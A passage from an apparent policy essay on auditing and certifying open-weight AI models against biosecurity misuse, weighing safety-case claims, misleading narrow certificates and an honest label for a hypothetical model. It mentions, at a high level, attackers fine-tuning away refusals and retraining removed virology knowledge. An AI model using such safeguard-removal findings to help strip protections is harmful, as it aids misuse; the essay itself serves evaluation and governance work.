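2. An attacker within the stated budget can't train the knowledge back in.
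3. Search tools and supplied documents don't make up for the missing knowledge.
4. An attacker with a larger budget gains little over what other available models already offer.

The auditor's tests support the first claim well and the second only partly. The evidence for the third has a serious gap. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models that lack knowledge of a subject use retrieved documents less effectively on complex real tasks than models that have it. They suspect this might be so, because human experts search better than novices. The fourth claim covers only marginal risk, so it leaves out the harm that can build up over many releases.

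Laying out the argument this way makes it harder for many successful tests to hide a gap. The argument can also include protections outside the model. The Centre for Future Generations suggests stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop some attackers whatever model they used. An auditor of the model couldn't verify that such screening works, so the certificate would have to list it as an assumption.

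One weakness of this method is that the developer usually writes the case and wants it to succeed. An independent reviewer should therefore try to refute each claim, and should be free to add claims the developer left out.

### Will people read a narrow certificate as a broad one?

Many readers will see only the word "certified", a problem Common Criteria has already had. Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002, based on requirements that assumed non-hostile users and a well-managed system. The certificate was accurate, but it was little evidence of how Windows would withstand determined attackers on the internet. A customer who saw only the certification level could easily have missed this.

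AI developers would have a strong incentive to encourage the same mistake. A company could choose the easiest criterion, pass it and advertise its model as independently certified. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes can let organisations meet commitments "in form but not in substance". A misleading certificate could do more harm than none if a hosting platform relaxed its own checks because of it.

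The main reply is that without outside checks, people have only the developer's word. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the decision to release an open-weight model rests entirely on its developer's judgement. Brundage and colleagues argue that even AAL-1 gives meaningful evidence beyond a company's self-assessment, although some other industries wouldn't count such a limited exercise as an audit.

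This reply justifies publishing narrow test results, but not calling every one a certificate. Standards Malaysia treats a safe's test report as applying only to the sample tested, not as a certificate of conformity. An auditor who has tested only the released file could likewise publish a report without issuing a badge for the developer's website.

Standards Malaysia also gives buyers of safes a table that links each grade to a suggested insurance value, so a jeweller doesn't need to understand resistance units. Open-weight models have no equivalent yet, and Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. Until somebody can translate audit results into decisions, the label itself has to state the important limits.

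For Larkspur-8B, an honest label might read: "Refusals can be removed in 40 minutes. Virology score stayed below 35% in 12 attacks of up to 200 GPU-hours. Applies only to the original file. Expires 30 April 2027." The auditor could let the developer mention the audit only if it used the whole label. A developer that found the label too unflattering could still release the model without it.
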